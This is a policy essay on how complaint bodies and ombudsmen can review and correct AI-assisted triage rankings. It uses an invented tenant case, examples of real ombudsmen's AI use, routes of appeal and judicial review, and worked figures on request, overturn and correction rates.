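Suppose 40 people a week ask for a review, and four of them have urgent cases that triage missed. If reviewers take a fresh look at each case and make a phone call, they spend 15 minutes per case, or ten hours a week, and find all four. If they check only the summary and score, they spend three minutes per case, or two hours a week, and find one. The fuller review takes eight more hours to find three more cases, or two hours and 40 minutes for each. That seems worthwhile at a body where a wrong ranking can make someone wait an extra 19 weeks, but it would not be if the queue clears in three days.

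Reviewers often have little time for each case. Worledge and colleagues studied the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where staff check requests for judgment against people who have not responded to a debt claim. The court's attorneys spend around four minutes on each file, which averages about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and 4% had defects that should have prevented it. The researchers' assistants spent 14 minutes on each case, but they also had a detailed checklist, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors more time alone would have prevented.

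Extra review time doesn't guarantee a correction. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on applications for US food benefits. The simulation allows five minutes for each problem the AI flags and assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review, which leaves one in five uncorrected.

The time a reviewer spends reading should depend on the file and on what the person could lose. A body can limit how many cases a reviewer takes in a day, as the EDPS recommends, and avoid setting a minimum. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check debt notices, but managers' targets rewarded them for how many they issued, and many went out without a proper check.

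### Whether the reviewer should use AI

There is a good case for letting human reviewers use more software, even though it may annoy someone who asked for a person to look again. This is mainly because files can be long. Some complainants send 300 pages, and a tired reviewer can miss a sentence as easily as a summary can omit it.

The best evidence in favour comes from the Los Angeles project. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, that checks a court file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and quotes the supporting passages so the user can check them in the original. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the evaluations were done with the assistant, and these were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about a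 quarter faster. Students using the assistant still followed some of its wrong recommendations, on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes.

Opponents can accept this result and still object to AI in a triage review. The students had a fixed list of questions, such as whether the file gave the date of the last payment, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might make a complaint urgent. A quotation also proves only that the quoted words are in the file, not that the software found everything else that mattered. A second summary from the same model could easily omit the asthma again.

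Explaining a recommendation doesn't remove the risk that a reviewer will accept it when it is wrong. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression with the help of software. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A confident sentence about why the tenant's case is routine might persuade a reviewer who would have ignored a score alone.

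In most cases, the length of the file probably determines whether AI is worth using. The tenant's letter takes five minutes to read, so AI could save very little time and might introduce another mistake. For a 300-page file, a tool that highlights passages about health, money or deadlines seems worth using, as long as the reviewer reads the passages in context and looks through the rest. In either case, the reviewer should record a provisional view before seeing any recommendation, and the reply should mention what the software did. This compromise fits the evidence on highlighting, but nobody seems to have tested it on complaints.

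### The tenant's review

Dana Reed takes the tenant's call, notes that the summary leaves out her son's asthma, and passes the request to a colleague who has never seen the case. The colleague opens the letter with the score hidden and reads all six pages in five minutes. The colleague finds the asthma and the two hospital visits on page four, and a description of the bedrooms on page two that doesn't include who sleeps where.

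The reviewer phones the tenant and learns that the boy sleeps in the worse of the two rooms and has started using his inhaler at night. Neither fact was in the letter, so even a perfect summary would have left them out. The reviewer writes: "Urgent. Child of six with asthma, two hospital visits since the mould appeared, sleeps in the affected room, symptoms at night."

Only then does the reviewer open the summary and the score. With the asthma added, the tool gives 0.30, so the omission probably caused the low ranking. The whole review takes about 15 minutes, and she gets this reply the next day:

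> We have made your complaint urgent. A caseworker who had not seen it before has read your whole letter and spoken to you. We changed the ranking because your son has asthma, has needed hospital treatment twice and sleeps in a room with mould. Our software left his illness out of its summary, and none of our staff checked it. We are sorry for this mistake, which delayed your complaint by three weeks. We will open your case on Monday. We will also ask your landlord to tell us within five working days how it will keep your son out of the damp room until the repairs are finished.

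If the reviewer had decided against her, "We have reviewed your case and the ranking was correct" would not have been an adequate reply, because she couldn't have told from it whether anyone had read page four.

### Repairing a wrong ranking

The tenant should get the place in the urgent queue that her original complaint date would have given her, which here is the front. Adding her to the back would make her wait behind people who complained after she did. Putting her first delays each of the other urgent cases by the time it takes to open one file.

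If the body wrongly screened out a complaint, it should reopen it under the original date, so that the weeks it spent closed don't count against any time limit in the scheme's own rules. The body usually can't extend a court's deadline, so the reviewer should check for one and warn the person immediately if it is close. Evidence may also have disappeared. For example, if the landlord has painted over the mould again, the body could ask for the contractor's photographs and job sheets.

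The tenant has lost three weeks, but the body can shorten the steps that remain. It can give the landlord less time to reply, assign an investigator immediately and ask for temporary measures, such as a dehumidifier or another room. When it calculates compensation from the landlord, it should include the weeks she waited in the wrong queue, because the bedroom was damp throughout.

The body itself may also owe her an apology and a modest payment if the delay caused her expense or distress. Shoosmiths note that people in the UK can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of data protection law. She would have to show that the ranking broke the law and that the delay harmed her. The harm could be hard to prove because her son was already ill.

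The EDPS recommends analysing the root cause of a failure, so that the organisation corrects the system and doesn't just blame the person using it. Here, the same software has summarised the other letters in the queue, so the body needs to check those too.

Suppose 600 routine cases are waiting. A search of the original letters for words such as "asthma", "inhaler" and "hospital" finds 90 that contain these words but whose summaries mention no illness. Staff read the 90 letters in seven and a half hours and find that 30 are urgent. The search will miss a parent who wrote only that "his chest is bad at night", so staff also read a random 50 of the remaining 510 letters. If two of those are urgent, there are probably about 20 urgent cases among the 510, although a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. That would be a good reason to read the other 460, which would take about 38 hours.

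Opening the 30 urgent cases takes up a week's places for routine cases. People who were ahead of all 30 in the queue wait a week longer, while people who were behind them wait no longer than before, because those cases were going to be opened first anyway. The body should tell people if their wait has grown. It should also look at complaints it screened out on the basis of similar summaries, because a search of waiting cases won't find them.

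## How complaint bodies have arranged review and appeal

The tenant in the invented example got a review because her complaint body lets people challenge their place in the queue. Most real bodies let people challenge a decision, such as a refusal to investigate, but treat a long wait as a service issue. People can usually ask for a second look at a refusal, while those waiting in the wrong queue are more likely to get an explanation or an apology.

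### What the bodies use AI for

The Commonwealth Ombudsman uses AI summaries to help staff allocate complaints and find the urgent ones. It also uses AI to fill in complaint forms from letters and emails. It says an officer has to confirm the entries before the office records them. Staff write every message to complainants themselves.

EWOSA, South Australia's energy and water ombudsman, uses AI for the follow-up questions on its complaint form. AI also drafts letters, which staff must approve, and helps check how well staff have handled complaints. Staff make the final assessments in these checks and decide every complaint.

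The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) is moving more slowly. It has been piloting call recording and transcription, and staff check the transcripts. One of its ombudsmen described preliminary assessments and determinations as a job for people, according to Insurance News' *AFCA in no rush on AI tools*.

In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service has given all staff access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat. It planned to pilot call transcription and a knowledge tool for caseworkers in spring 2026, but does not use AI to decide cases, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about English councils and care providers, has a chatbot that explains what it can and can't investigate. It has also looked at using AI for administrative tasks in investigations, according to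 its *Introducing the new virtual assistant* (2026).

The Ombuds Group, which runs British dispute schemes for customers of businesses such as railways and furniture shops, has gone further by adopting a platform called Ctrl AI across all its schemes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Ombuds Group adopts Ctrl AI for dispute resolution*). The software works on evidence and consistency, and a named handler signs off each output. *AI, Small Voices and Access to Justice*, published by the group's furniture and home improvement scheme, FHIO, says handlers should check outputs against the original evidence. That check would help someone like the tenant only if handlers look for omissions as well as mistakes.

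A Brazilian federal ombudsperson's office is testing an AI agent that summarises each submission, assesses whether the office can deal with it and suggests what to do next. Staff make the final decision. The pilot costs about $30 a month, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. At that price, a small office could start using AI at intake without the large purchase that would often prompt managers to ask how people can challenge the results.

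### Who can look again

Complaint bodies have three main ways to correct their own work. Another officer can review the file, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Reconsiderations, reviews and service delivery complaints* and the Queensland Ombudsman's *Internal review requests procedure* describe. A more senior person can take over the decision, as at the Financial Ombudsman Service. An independent assessor can examine how staff treated someone, without changing the outcome, as AFCA's *About the Independent Assessor* explains. A court is the usual next step after any of these.

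| Route | Who looks again | What the person can challenge | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, reconsideration | The officer who decided, sometimes with a supervisor | A decision that seems wrong or unclear | About 10 business days |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, review | An officer with no part in the decision | An error or overlooked information that the reconsideration didn't fix | 15 business days to say whether a review will go ahead; two months in all |
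| Queensland Ombudsman, internal review | A reviewer with no substantial part in the case | The decision, on stated grounds | About three months |
| Financial Ombudsman Service, second stage | An ombudsman | The investigator's view of the case | Varies; 77% of all cases end within six months, leaving out car finance commission |
| AFCA, determination | An ombudsman or another senior decision-maker | The preliminary assessment | Varies |
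| Independent assessors at the Financial Ombudsman Service and AFCA | Someone the board appoints | The service, but not the outcome | Varies |

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which covers the National Health Service in England and UK government departments, also review their own decisions. They mainly look for factual errors and evidence that staff missed. Both are under pressure from high demand. *Annual review of complaints launched* (2025) reports that the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received more than 20,000 complaints in 2024-25, and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* describes record demand.

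### Internal review

A complainant to the Commonwealth Ombudsman has three months to ask for a reconsideration, which normally goes to the officer who made the decision. This is quick and works well when the officer simply missed something, such as a page of a letter, but less well when the officer read the page and thought it unimportant.

The complainant can then ask for a review by someone new, but has no right to one. A review manager decides whether to allow it, and disagreeing with the original decision "without a reason" is not enough. The reviewer considers whether the officer dealt with all the issues and reached a reasonable decision. The office reviews each decision only once. Someone who applied immediately at each stage could wait about 11 weeks for the final answer.

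These rules matter because many complaints end at intake. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 26,038 complaints in 2025 and had investigated 495 of them, about 2%, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. In 2020 it investigated 4,745 of 27,038, or nearly 18%. The office warns against reading this as a fall in activity, since it also makes preliminary inquiries, gives advice and passes complaints to the agency concerned. It transferred 6,521 of the 2025 complaints to other bodies, and in 5,922 cases it told people to go to the agency first. But in 4,261 cases, staff used their discretion to decide that an investigation wasn't warranted.

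For most complainants, then, the decision they might want to challenge is a decision not to investigate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman intends to make these decisions faster, according to its *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026). A quick refusal with clear reasons is better than a slow one because it leaves complainants more time to try elsewhere. But the office also counts a fall in the average cost of closing a complaint as a success, and careful reconsideration adds to that cost.

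Queensland's reviewers have broader formal powers: they can confirm, amend or revoke a decision, or reopen the case, according to a guide from the Queensland Ombudsman. Review requests go into a separate queue, but the person gets monthly updates and can ask for priority, for example because another appeal depends on the result. If the office refuses, it explains why. A complaint body could also let tenants who need it ask for priority on the original complaint, and explain any refusal.

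### A second tier

At the Financial Ombudsman Service, an investigator first gives a view on the complaint. Either side can then ask an ombudsman to decide, without having to show that the investigator made an error. This protects both sides better than a discretionary review, because a different person makes a new decision and neither side has to persuade a manager to allow it. If the consumer accepts the ombudsman's decision, it binds the firm.

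Similarly, if the parties to an AFCA complaint don't accept a preliminary assessment, the case can go to a determination, which binds the financial firm if the complainant accepts it.

A second tier takes a lot of resources, and people use it more when they can. The Financial Ombudsman Service resolved about 46,000 fewer cases than it had budgeted for in 2025/26, partly because more people asked for an ombudsman. Having other people manage staff let ombudsmen concentrate on cases and issue an extra 10,000 decisions. The service still ended the year with 157,990 open cases, although legal and regulatory problems had blocked more than half of them.

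The second tier also depends on the case getting through the first. In March 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service and the financial regulator consulted on a registration stage, so that only cases ready for investigation would reach caseworkers. They also proposed new rules on which complaints the service can dismiss. Subject to the consultation, the service hoped to introduce both in autumn 2026. A registration stage could save a lot of time chasing documents. But a complaint that never gets past registration would have no investigator's view for an ombudsman to reconsider, so people would need a way to challenge the registration result.

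A chatbot can stop a complaint even earlier. If the tenant asks one whether an ombudsman can help with damp and it wrongly sends her elsewhere, she might never complain, and there would be no decision to review. A complaint body could reduce this risk by adding a line, whenever its chatbot sends people elsewhere, inviting them to complain anyway and let a person decide.

### Assessors who look only at service

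The title "independent assessor" can mislead people into expecting an appeal. The assessor at the Financial Ombudsman Service considers matters such as delay and the tone of letters, but can't say whether the service was right to uphold or reject a complaint. AFCA's assessor can't review the merits of a decision either, including a decision that a complaint falls outside AFCA's rules.

AFCA's assessor closed 276 complaints in 2023-24 but issued 64 assessments. Another 206 complaints fell outside the assessor's terms of reference, some because they concerned the merits and others because they came too early or too late. Many people seem to learn the limits of the assessor's role only after they complain. Where the assessor upheld a complaint, the result was usually modest, with 34 apologies and $11,100 in compensation for distress and inconvenience over the year. AFCA accepted every recommendation.

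The Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,876 complaints about its own service in 2025/26. Its assessor reviewed 525 cases, up from 481 the year before, and made recommendations in about 205 of them (39%). That is a fairly high rate, though people who take a complaint this far probably have stronger cases than average. According to Harris, careless use of AI by consumers leads to some mistaken service complaints, and dealing with these slows the response to everyone else.

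An assessor can still recommend changes to how a body manages its queues in general. AFCA's assessor recommended that staff record discretionary decisions, such as expediting a case, and explain them properly to complainants. If a body did this for every priority decision, people like the tenant would at least learn that a person or an automated system had ranked their case.

None of these figures show how often a review changed a result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's statistics list how complaints ended, but not how many reviews people requested or how many decisions changed. The Financial Ombudsman Service's published service standards cover quality, speed, customer experience and cost, but not how often an ombudsman disagreed with an investigator. An outsider therefore can't tell from these publications whether asking for a review is worthwhile.

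### The promise that AI never makes decisions

Almost all these bodies promise that people will make the decisions. Insurance News' *Ombudsman ‘will never use AI’ for dispute rulings* quotes the firmest promise, from AFCA's lead insurance ombudsman: "We will never use AI to make decisions". The promise is probably true if it means, as the speakers intend, that a person decides who wins. Whether it covers the tenant's problem depends on what counts as a decision.

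The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the office's policy for its own staff, forbids using AI to make discretionary decisions under legislation, including what action to take on a complaint. Staff must personally consider each party's arguments and must not ask AI to recommend a decision. The ban does not cover internal administrative work such as "categorisation, allocation or triage" that doesn't change the outcome for the people affected. It therefore does not cover an AI summary that helps set the tenant's priority.

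The exception applies only if the outcome stays the same. A long delay can change the outcome, for example if the landlord paints over the evidence while the complaint is pending. A body that relies on this kind of exception should check which types of complaint get worse with time.

The office has a reasonable defence, which is that the AI affects when someone looks at a case, not whether they do. A member of staff assesses the circumstances of every complaint, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Managing Complaints* (2026). If the wait is short, a wrong ranking does little harm. Most people would never notice their ranking if the office met the target in its *Parliamentary Complaint Handling Procedures* (2019) of finishing 70% of complaints about government agencies within seven days and 90% within 30.

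Some people wait longer, however. When the office released its figures in 2026, 317 complaints from 2024 were still open after more than a year. A small share of cases can therefore wait long enough for a wrong ranking to matter, though the figures don't show whether triage contributed to these delays.

Suppose the tenant had complained to an office with these rules and wrote to ask why nothing had happened. She could make a service delivery complaint, because delay is one of the listed subjects. A senior officer would aim to reply within 30 calendar days. The listed results are an explanation, an apology or a service improvement, and don't include moving her case up the queue. She couldn't ask for reconsideration either, because that requires a decision.

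She could also write to the office's address for complaints about AI. Staff would record her message as feedback about the service and pass it to the officer responsible for the tool. That officer would consider whether the problem was an "AI incident" or whether the tool, its safeguards or the staff training should change. This might help later complainants, but the policy doesn't require the officer to return to her case. One omission might not count as an incident, because under the policy some plausible errors are expected from AI systems and are a safety concern only when they exceed the expected level or get past the controls.

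The summary may also no longer exist. Under the policy, AI summaries are temporary working material that the office doesn't normally have to keep, though it may choose to. If staff deleted the summary before she complained, nobody could check whether it had mentioned her son. Keeping each summary until the case closes and the time for a review has passed would easily solve this.

In practice, her best chance is to phone and say that her son has asthma and sleeps in the damp room. The Commonwealth Ombudsman can already move a complaint forward for urgency or vulnerability, and the officer who answers can do so without a formal review. The Financial Ombudsman Service also trains its staff to identify vulnerable people early and prioritise their cases where appropriate. But she has to know that the information is missing, and these arrangements don't entitle her to a second look at the ranking.

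Complaint bodies take other organisations' delays seriously, so it is odd that they treat their own so lightly. Slow claim handling was the most common issue in complaints to AFCA in 2025, with 9,274 of the 111,373 complaints, according to Insurance Business' *AFCA complaints hit record high in 2025*. Such delays also largely drove a 29% rise in complaints about pension funds, according to AFCA (2026). Someone kept waiting by an insurer can bring a dispute and win compensation for the delay, whereas a complaint about AFCA's own delays goes to an assessor who can recommend an apology and a small payment.

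A more accurate promise would be "A person will decide your complaint. Software helps us decide how soon." The second sentence would tell people that software affects their wait, so they could ask about it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's policy has already adopted Australia's AI ethics principles, one of which calls for a timely way to challenge an AI system's use or results when the system significantly affects someone. A short review of priority rankings would put that principle into practice.

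### High-volume systems in India and Colombia

A system that handles hundreds of thousands of cases can't re-examine each one at length. In India, anyone who is dissatisfied can appeal, but only after an official has closed the complaint. Colombia lets certain officials challenge the selection of cases.

India's Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS) is an online portal that receives around two million complaints about government departments a year. Government guidelines issued in August 2024 gave departments 21 days to resolve a complaint. In 2023, officials launched an AI system, built with the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, that analyses complaints by subject, place and department to help officials find common causes. Which officer receives a complaint has depended largely on the category the person picks on the form. The government has since planned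 a version with more AI, so software may now do more of the sorting.

When an officer closes a complaint, the portal asks the person to rate the result. Someone who rates it as poor can appeal to a more senior official. The appeal is easy to find because it is offered with the decision, and it requires no legal knowledge. Its main weakness is that the senior official works in the department the person complained about. The person also can't appeal while the complaint is waiting, but can send a reminder. If the tenant used this system, a reminder that mentioned her son might help her more than the appeal.

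In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge for quick protection of a basic constitutional right through a claim known as a *tutela*, for example when a health insurer refuses treatment. All the rulings go to the Constitutional Court, which receives hundreds of thousands a year and picks a few hundred to review. In 2020 the Court presented PretorIA, a tool that searches the rulings for features the Court has defined, labels them and produces statistics. The Court said the tool helps the people who make the selection, and judges still choose the cases.

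Colombia's Constitutional Court selects cases for review from a huge number, and its judges don't have to give reasons for leaving one out. But Colombian law provides a second chance called insistence. Under Article 33 of Decree 2591 of 1991, any judge of the Court or the national human rights ombudsman can ask the Court to take a case it left out if a review might clarify the scope of a right or prevent serious harm. Later rules gave the same power to the inspector general and the state's legal defence agency, and set a limit of 15 days.

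The person concerned can't insist directly and has to persuade one of these officials to do so. This keeps the number of requests manageable, but it probably favours people with a lawyer or a cause that attracts attention. One advantage over most complaint bodies' arrangements is that "serious harm" is a ground for reversing a triage result. An official who reads the ruling itself may also notice something PretorIA's labels left out.

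A complaint body could offer everyone an easy way to ask for a review when it ranks their case, rather than when it closes the case, as India does. It could also let doctors, social workers and advice agencies ask for a second look, much as Colombian officials can. A nurse treating a tenant's son, for example, might know that his bedroom is dangerous long before the tenant learns that software ranked her complaint. Both countries may have changed their software since these accounts were written, so anyone copying the arrangements should check how the tools work now.

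### Where a case can go after internal review

If the complaint body won't change its decision, the person can usually go to a data protection authority or a court. Neither simply decides the complaint again in the body's place, as a further appeal would.

| Route | What it can order | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Access to the summary, correction of wrong data, a human review the law requires, or an end to unlawful processing; in many countries, a fine | Decide the complaint about the landlord |
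| Judicial review of the complaint body | Cancel an unlawful refusal and make the body decide again | Normally, decide the complaint or order the body to uphold it |
| Court claim against the landlord | Repairs and compensation | Correct the complaint body's mistake |
| Court claim against the complaint body | Compensation for a breach of data protection law; in some countries, an order to respect the person's data rights | Reopen the complaint just because the body got it wrong |

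Complaining to a data protection authority suits the tenant if the body refuses to show her the summary, or ignores her request for human intervention when the law entitles her to it. In the EU and the UK, the authority can order the body to comply, but she would have to go to court for compensation. In Australia, the privacy commissioner can also award compensation. The authority is concerned with how the body used her data, so it won't consider whether the landlord should have fixed the damp. It also has some freedom over how far to pursue a complaint.

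This can be a slow way to get a complaint moved up a queue. CK, the woman in the EU ruling on explanations, was still in litigation about six years after she won her court order. The authority is more useful against a practice that affects many people, such as sending automatic refusals that nobody checks.

In a judicial review, a court can examine whether a public body acted lawfully, for example whether it ignored something it had to consider or misunderstood its own powers. The English courts have accepted since the 1990s that they can review the Parliamentary Ombudsman, but they are reluctant to interfere with its wide discretion over what to investigate. A refusal that rests on a plain mistake, such as a wrong date, is easier to challenge than one that rests on an officer's judgement.

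When a person wins in court, the body usually has to decide again. According to Robert's freedom of information request, *Decision notice dated 31 August 2023*, the Federal Court of Australia cancelled a decision by a delegate of the Commonwealth Ombudsman in March 2024 and ordered the office to determine a man's application according to law. The office could have reached the same result the second time, provided it did so lawfully. The case concerned an application rather than a refusal to investigate, but the court's usual remedy is the same for both.

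The deadline for seeking judicial review can pass before an internal review ends. Australia's main judicial review statute normally gives someone 28 days from receiving the decision and reasons, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman's two internal stages can take about 11 weeks. In England, a claimant must act promptly and within three months at the latest. Courts can extend these limits and often expect people to try internal review first, but an extension is not guaranteed, so anyone considering a claim should get advice before the internal review ends.

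A low ranking is harder to challenge than a refusal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman states in its policy that triage is unlikely to be a statutory decision. If a court agreed, it might have nothing to review. In *Pintarich*, a court similarly held that a computer-generated letter to an Australian taxpayer was not a decision. Australian law also allows people to challenge a failure to make a decision, which better suits someone whose complaint has waited a long time. But they would have to show that the office had a duty to decide and had taken unreasonably long. A court order would then require the office to make a decision, but the office could still decide not to investigate.

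Judicial review is mainly for public functions, so a challenge to a private scheme may have to rely on the scheme's contract or rules. Australian law makes an exception for the Australian Financial Complaints Authority's decisions on pension funds, which the parties can appeal to the Federal Court on a question of law.

The tenant can usually sue her landlord in court whatever the complaint body decides, unless she has accepted an outcome that settles the dispute. For example, a consumer who accepts a final decision from the Financial Ombudsman Service generally can't sue the firm for more over the same complaint. The tenant should check whether the deadline for a court claim keeps running while her complaint waits in the queue. Free complaint bodies exist because court fees and the risk of paying the other side's costs put many people off suing.

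Suing the complaint body is less promising because many ombudsmen are legally protected from damages claims over work they did in good faith. A claim under data protection law may still be possible.

If her son's bedroom is dangerous now, the fastest legal remedy is probably an urgent court order against the landlord. It would deal directly with the damp, and she wouldn't have to prove that anyone had misread her letter.

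## Measuring whether the right works

Suppose the tenant's complaint body published the review figures that most bodies leave out. In one year, its software ranked 8,600 complaints as routine. People asked for a review of 175 of those rankings, and reviewers moved about four cases to the urgent queue. A manager could see this as good news because few people objected and reviewers agreed with the software in about 98% of the cases they reviewed.

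A tool that had missed 150 urgent cases could produce the same figures. People who never learn of their ranking can't contest it, and those who do ask for a review are not typical of the rest.

### Three rates and a worked example

The request rate is the share of affected people who ask for a review. The overturn rate is the share of reviews that change the result. The correction rate is the share of all cases missed in triage that reviews put right. A body can calculate the first two from its own records, but for the third it has to find out how many cases triage missed, including those where nobody asked for a review.

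In this invented example, the body receives 10,000 complaints in a year, of which 1,000 are urgent. The tool flags 1,400 complaints as urgent, 850 correctly and 550 wrongly. It ranks the other 8,600 as routine, including 150 that are urgent. If 4% of the people with those 150 missed cases ask for a review, that is six people. If reviewers correct 70% of those six cases, they correct about four (4.2 on average). If 2% of the 8,450 people whose cases really are routine also ask for a review, that adds 169 requests.

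| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | 175 requests from 8,600 people | 2.0% |
| Overturn rate | 4.2 changes in 175 reviews | 2.4% |
| Correction rate | 4.2 corrections of 150 missed cases | 2.8% |

The three results are close only by coincidence. The correction rate is the share of people with missed cases who ask for review, multiplied by the share of those cases that reviewers correct, or 0.04 × 0.70 = 2.8%. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 4%. If half the people with missed cases asked, the same imperfect reviewers would raise it to 35%. This body would therefore gain much more from a better notice than from better reviewers.

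The overturn rate counts bad changes as well as good ones. If reviewers wrongly moved up 5% of the 169 routine cases, the overturn rate would triple to about 7%, while the correction rate would stay at 2.8%.

### What appeal figures from other systems show

The most detailed figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the government health cover that older Americans are entitled to. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all refusals.

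Finding the share of refusals that were mistakes requires checking a random sample, because neither the 80% nor the 9% figure measures it. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, had coding experts and doctors examine a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. In 3% of the sample, the insurer had wrongly refused a request and then reversed its decision within three months.

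Insurers had therefore corrected roughly a quarter of their wrong refusals. They reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that anyone appealed, but the other three-quarters or so, which nobody had appealed, still stood after three months. The fraction is rough because it depends on a handful of reversals. It is still the closest figure here to a real correction rate, which cannot be inferred from the overturn rate.

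Appeals can also succeed for reasons other than a mistake. Sometimes the doctor left out a document and supplied it later. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that some reversals are strategic. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to refuse many requests and reverse the refusals that people appeal.

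That might help explain the pattern for nursing care. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals for skilled nursing facilities, and insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. For long-term care hospitals, people appealed twice as often but won only 36% of the time. The office is worried about the 82% of nursing refusals that nobody appealed.

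Insurers' own published figures are less useful. Since March 2026 many have had to publish the percentage of refusals they reverse on appeal, but not the number of appeals. A figure of 0% could therefore mean that every appeal failed or that there were none (KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026). A complaint body should publish the counts as well as the percentage.

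The share of decisions overturned can depend heavily on what an office counts as overturned. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that hear disputes with online platforms under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content in question. Where the Centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Users won about 88% of cases if the defaults are included, but only the 59% figure is based on a review of the content.

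Winning may also change nothing, because these decisions don't bind the platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, draws on the 2025 reports of five dispute settlement bodies. Its clearest figures come from User Rights in Berlin, where Eder and Russo work. Complainants there ended up with what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases but in under 7% of cases about Meta's platforms. A complaint body should likewise record a correction only once staff have moved the case.

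The number of requests depends heavily on access. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, after it began to accept disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, so the increase does not mean that platforms became nine times worse. The Centre's earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) links people's awareness of the right partly to how prominently each platform tells them about it.

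These percentages don't carry over directly to complaint triage. A patient receives a refusal and has a doctor who can appeal, and a social media user can see that an account has gone. Someone placed low in a queue has no such prompt, so a request rate well below 11.5% would not be surprising unless the body sends a clear notice. People whose complaints are screened out are a closer match, because they do get a refusal. In both cases, a review process can correct nearly every mistake that reaches it and still leave most mistakes in place.

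### Who does not ask

Even when everyone gets a notice, some groups appeal less often. Cook County, which includes Chicago, uses an algorithm to value homes for property tax and mails each owner the result. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examined 3.7 million of these valuations from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed against about 13% of them, and half of those appeals lowered the value.

When one home was valued about 2.7 times as high as another, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, after appealing, 23 points more likely to win. But the county has tended to overvalue cheaper homes relative to their sale prices, so the owners with the most reason to appeal were less likely to do it.

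Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents also appealed less often and were less likely to hire someone to represent them. But those who did appeal won more often and got larger reductions. Liu thinks this fits with owners there appealing only when the mistake is obvious, though the data don't show how many of those who didn't appeal had good grounds. A complaint body shouldn't assume from a group's unusually high overturn rate that reviews serve that group well, because many people with less obvious cases may not have appealed.

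Several things probably keep people from challenging decisions. KFF has suggested that patients may not know about appeals or may find them intimidating, according to Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) is the UK data protection regulator's draft assessment of what its new guidance would cost and achieve. It lists unclear routes for challenging a decision, poor explanations and not knowing that software made the decision. It adds that people who can't switch to another provider may feel powerless to challenge a public body.

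Court records are a poor guide to these reasons. Lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 74% of the legal disputes Stewart examined, and not understanding the system was the main obstacle in only 7%. But as Stewart warns, someone who never understood that there was anything to challenge probably never went to court. A complaint body could learn more by phoning 100 randomly chosen people in its routine queue who didn't ask for a review, to find out whether they knew they could. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 17 hours, and some would also turn up missed cases.

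### What each method costs

The ICO's assessment lists time spent on review requests as a cost but doesn't estimate it. It does value an hour of a manager's time at £35, based on median pay of £29 plus 22% for other employment costs. A caseworker's time would probably cost less, so the amounts below are on the high side.

As in the earlier examples, a review with a phone call takes 15 minutes and reading a letter takes five. The table assumes that anyone who reads the whole letter recognises an urgent case. It also assumes that the 860 cases marked routine with scores closest to the threshold include 60 of the 150 missed urgent cases.

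| Method | Cases examined | Staff hours | Cost | Missed cases found and corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 175 | 44 | £1,500 | 4 | 10.4 |
| Random audit | 500 | 42 | £1,500 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Extra checks near the threshold | 860 | 72 | £2,500 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Reading every routine letter | 8,600 | 717 | £25,100 | 150 | 4.8 |

Review on request takes the most time per correction. People whose cases were missed are only twice as likely as others to ask for a review, and each review takes three times as long as reading a letter. Even if readers overlooked three in ten urgent cases, reading every letter would still take less time, at 6.8 hours per correction.

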